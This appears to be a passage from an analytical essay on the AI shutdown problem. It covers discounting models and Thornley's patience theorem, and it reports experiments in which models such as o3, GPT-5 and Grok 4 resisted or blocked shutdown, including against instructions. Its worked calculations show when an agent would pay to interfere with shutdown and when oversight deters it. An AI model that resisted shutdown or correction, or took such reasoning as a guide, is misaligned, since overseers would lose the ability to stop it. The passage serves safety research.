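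Oversight that defeats half of all attempts to avoid shutdown would therefore deter this agent when the shutdown risk is 1 percent. It would not deter an agent with γ = 0.999, which would try with only a 9 percent chance of success.

The model also holds p fixed, although developers would probably respond to how the agent behaves. If good conduct lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the agent with γ = 0.99 would have much less reason to interfere. If nervous developers instead raised the risk to 10 percent whatever the agent did, it would give up 90 steps rather than 48.75 to avoid shutdown. A general threat of shutdown therefore strengthens the incentive to interfere, while a threat that applies only to agents that interfere weakens it.

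Saklakov considers the developers' response in a separate game. If the agent would gain by removing the risk of shutdown, developers who know this will shut it down first, so cooperation can't last. If the agent would lose by removing the risk, cooperation can be stable. Saklakov also treats cooperation as impossible when the agent is exactly indifferent, but this seems to be a mistake. Such an agent has no reason to interfere, and developers who expect it to cooperate have no reason to shut it down.

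Another assumption is that the agent gains nothing by waiting. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk must give up 40 steps of reward to remove the risk now, but only 20 to remove it in ten steps' time. Acting now is worth 59, and never acting is worth about 50. Waiting ten steps and then acting is worth about 74, after allowing for the chance of shutdown in the meantime. An agent that would give up less reward by acting later may therefore cooperate today without intending to cooperate later.

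The model's agent also cares only about rewards it receives while running. If it cared only about the work and had the database agent's 95 percent chance of an equally good successor, it would give up only 3.7 steps at γ = 0.99 instead of 48.75.

How much the agent values being shut down also matters, because it can now change its risk of shutdown. It would give up about 24 steps to lower that risk if each step after shutdown were worth half as much to it as a step of running, and none if the two were worth the same.

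Saklakov represents an agent that respects human control by making C infinite. The agent then never interferes, but this follows directly from the assumption. A real agent's reluctance to interfere might be strong but finite. A reluctance equivalent to 100 steps of reward would restrain the agent with γ = 0.99 at any shutdown risk, but would not restrain the agent with γ = 0.999 at a 1 percent risk.

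### Thornley's theorem about patience

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about patience without assuming a constant discount factor or any particular chance of shutdown. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In one of three theorems, Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up early on to influence whether somebody presses the button later.

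The theorem measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, its utility, and applies to agents that meet these conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It is indifferent between two futures that have the same utility at every step and the same date of shutdown.
- Its preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good.
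- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It is at least slightly patient. In some case it would give up utility at an earlier step for a larger amount at a later one, and would refuse an early gain that caused a large enough loss later.

In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover no facts at step 1 and 101 at step 2 than 50 at step 1 and none at step 2. It is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it discovers nothing. So it considers discovering 50 facts at step 1 and then shutting down exactly as good as discovering 50 at step 1, none at step 2, and then shutting down. It therefore prefers discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1 and shutting down, and would give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

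This doesn't take much patience. If the agent's discount factor γ is constant, any value above 0.495 is enough. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 90 facts, and a perfectly patient agent would give up 100.

The general proof works the same way. It compares any future in which the agent would make such a trade with one in which shutdown comes just before the later step. If the agent likes continuing at least as much as shutting down, it will accept an early loss to continue and collect the larger later gain. If it prefers to shut down, it will accept an early loss to avoid continuing with a worse future. The theorem doesn't determine which of these preferences an agent will have, so a patient agent might accept a loss to *cause* its own shutdown.

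Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it doesn't care how a given set of utilities is arranged over time. This matches the definition used so far, because the futures Thornley compares are certain. An agent that hurries only because it might be shut down therefore counts as perfectly patient, and the theorem applies to it in full.

One remedy Thornley suggests is to train agents to be impatient by giving them smaller rewards for later achievements. This would work only if the agents had real pure time preference. Developers could also make an agent hurry by shutting it down often, but this would be no substitute, as the example of the two agents with a weight of 0.8991 shows.

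Real impatience makes an agent a poor choice for long projects. Even without any shutdown risk, an agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of only ten steps. Thornley accepts this trade-off and thinks the remedy depends on whether people can keep the sacrifice needed to interfere with shutdown larger than a usefully patient agent would accept.

Developers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity to interfere. Greater patience makes both problems worse, because a more patient agent will give up more to find other ways of interfering and has more to gain from them.

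### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether such arguments show that it would be hard to shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. He targets another of Thornley's theorems, on which an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running and doesn't mind interfering with the button. He doesn't discuss the theorem about patience.

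Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. An agent might prefer to keep running until it gets that request, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring it.

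This objection could reverse the prediction of the theorem about patience without refuting the theorem itself. If a shutdown request convinces an agent that continuing would be disastrous, the agent will prefer to shut down, and a more patient agent will give up more to make sure that it does.

However, whether a request to shut down makes an agent more or less willing to stop depends on what the agent cares about. Saklakov's agent cares only about its own rewards, so it treats the request only as evidence that shutdown has become more likely. If the request raises p from 1 percent to 50 percent, the agent with γ = 0.99 will give up as much as 97 steps' worth of reward to prevent shutdown, instead of 48.75.

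Thorstad thinks that those who expect a catastrophe must explain why an advanced agent would care so little about people's wishes. He is right that neither model shows that it would, since Saklakov assumes it and Thornley's theorem about patience doesn't specify the agent's goals. But even if he is right about catastrophes, agents may still resist shutdown in ordinary cases, where a request to shut down is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

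Thorstad also argues that some remedies make agents less useful. Thornley has explored agents with incomplete preferences, which prefer neither a longer run nor a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in a simple simulated world, where pressing a button could lengthen the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but they chose between a short game and a long one at random. Thorstad points out that they would do this even if the long game offered far more coins.

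Whether an agent's indifference between a short run and a long one is a problem depends on what makes the longer run possible. If a cleaning robot has to recharge its battery to finish a building, its owner would want it to recharge, and indifference would be a real loss. But if the robot can run longer only by preventing a shutdown its owner wants, indifference is what the design is meant to produce.

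### Experiments with shutdown

Thorstad looks most closely at an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen AI models a series of math problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

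Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The team counted the model as complying only if it let the shutdown happen immediately. This standard is stricter than the one Schlatter and colleagues used, because a model that first looked around or tried to save its work counted as not complying.

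| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come, and to allow it | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been trying to finish the math problems and didn't know which instruction took priority. In a third of the cases where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, it questioned in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

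These results count against the idea that the AI models valued survival for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about the incentive in Saklakov's model, which comes from future rewards. An agent whose goal is to finish a task has no more reward to protect once the task is done, so it would have no reason to resist shutdown even if it were perfectly patient. Telling an AI model that shutdown takes priority also changes what counts as success.

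A commenter on the post made a related objection, that the models may well recognize that staying on would help them finish but give more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing a particular task is enough to explain the results, which give no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. Both could be right about these models. They disagree mainly about whether such reasoning will become stronger as developers train AI for longer tasks.

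None of these versions tests survival discounting, because none varies the chance of shutdown. The models learned that a particular action would definitely lead to shutdown, and the researchers varied the instructions, the timing and what would happen afterward.

A much larger study, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models in 142 simulated situations. In each, a user left the model to make a decision that could lead to its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models acted to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26.4 percent of nearly 7,000 trials. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

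Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in 12 of these situations. When models faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, they blocked the outcome their user needed in 12 percent of trials, down from 24 percent. This fits the idea that an agent has less reason to interfere when it has less to lose. However, the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

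Another change made the work less likely to fail without the model. This roughly halved the share of trials in which models gave the task as their reason for interfering, from about 12 to 6 percent, but not the share in which they mentioned their own fate. An agent that cares about its work should respond this way to a good successor.

A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of trials, but in 54 percent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the increase suggests that a concern for results explains part of the resistance.

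However, the chance that work will fail without the agent is different from the agent's own hazard, and the study varied only how severe the loss would be, not how likely it was. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the hazard in their tournaments, but the players could not affect it.

An experiment could vary the chance of shutdown and let the agent give up points to remove it, as an ordinary option within the rules. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and earns a point at each step, but the agent may be shut down after any step. Before starting, it can give up 10 points to remove that risk. A patient agent (γ = 1) should do so if the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step, which would lose it about 37 points on average, but not if the chance is 0.1 percent, which would lose it only about 5. An agent with γ = 0.95 should keep its points at both levels but give up the 10 points if the chance is 10 percent.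 The level of risk at which an agent starts giving up the points would therefore help separate its pure time preference from the chance of shutdown.

Such a test would work only if the model made consistent trade-offs, and older models often didn't. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models more points in a game if they accepted a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or closer oversight, or gave up free time. They varied the severity of the consequence or the amount of free time on offer. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only 5 showed a coherent one.

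Mikaelson and colleagues also varied whether the game was in its final round or more rounds would follow. A model that only maximized points would have less reason to avoid shutdown in the final round, when it has no future points to lose. The models' choices didn't fit this pattern.
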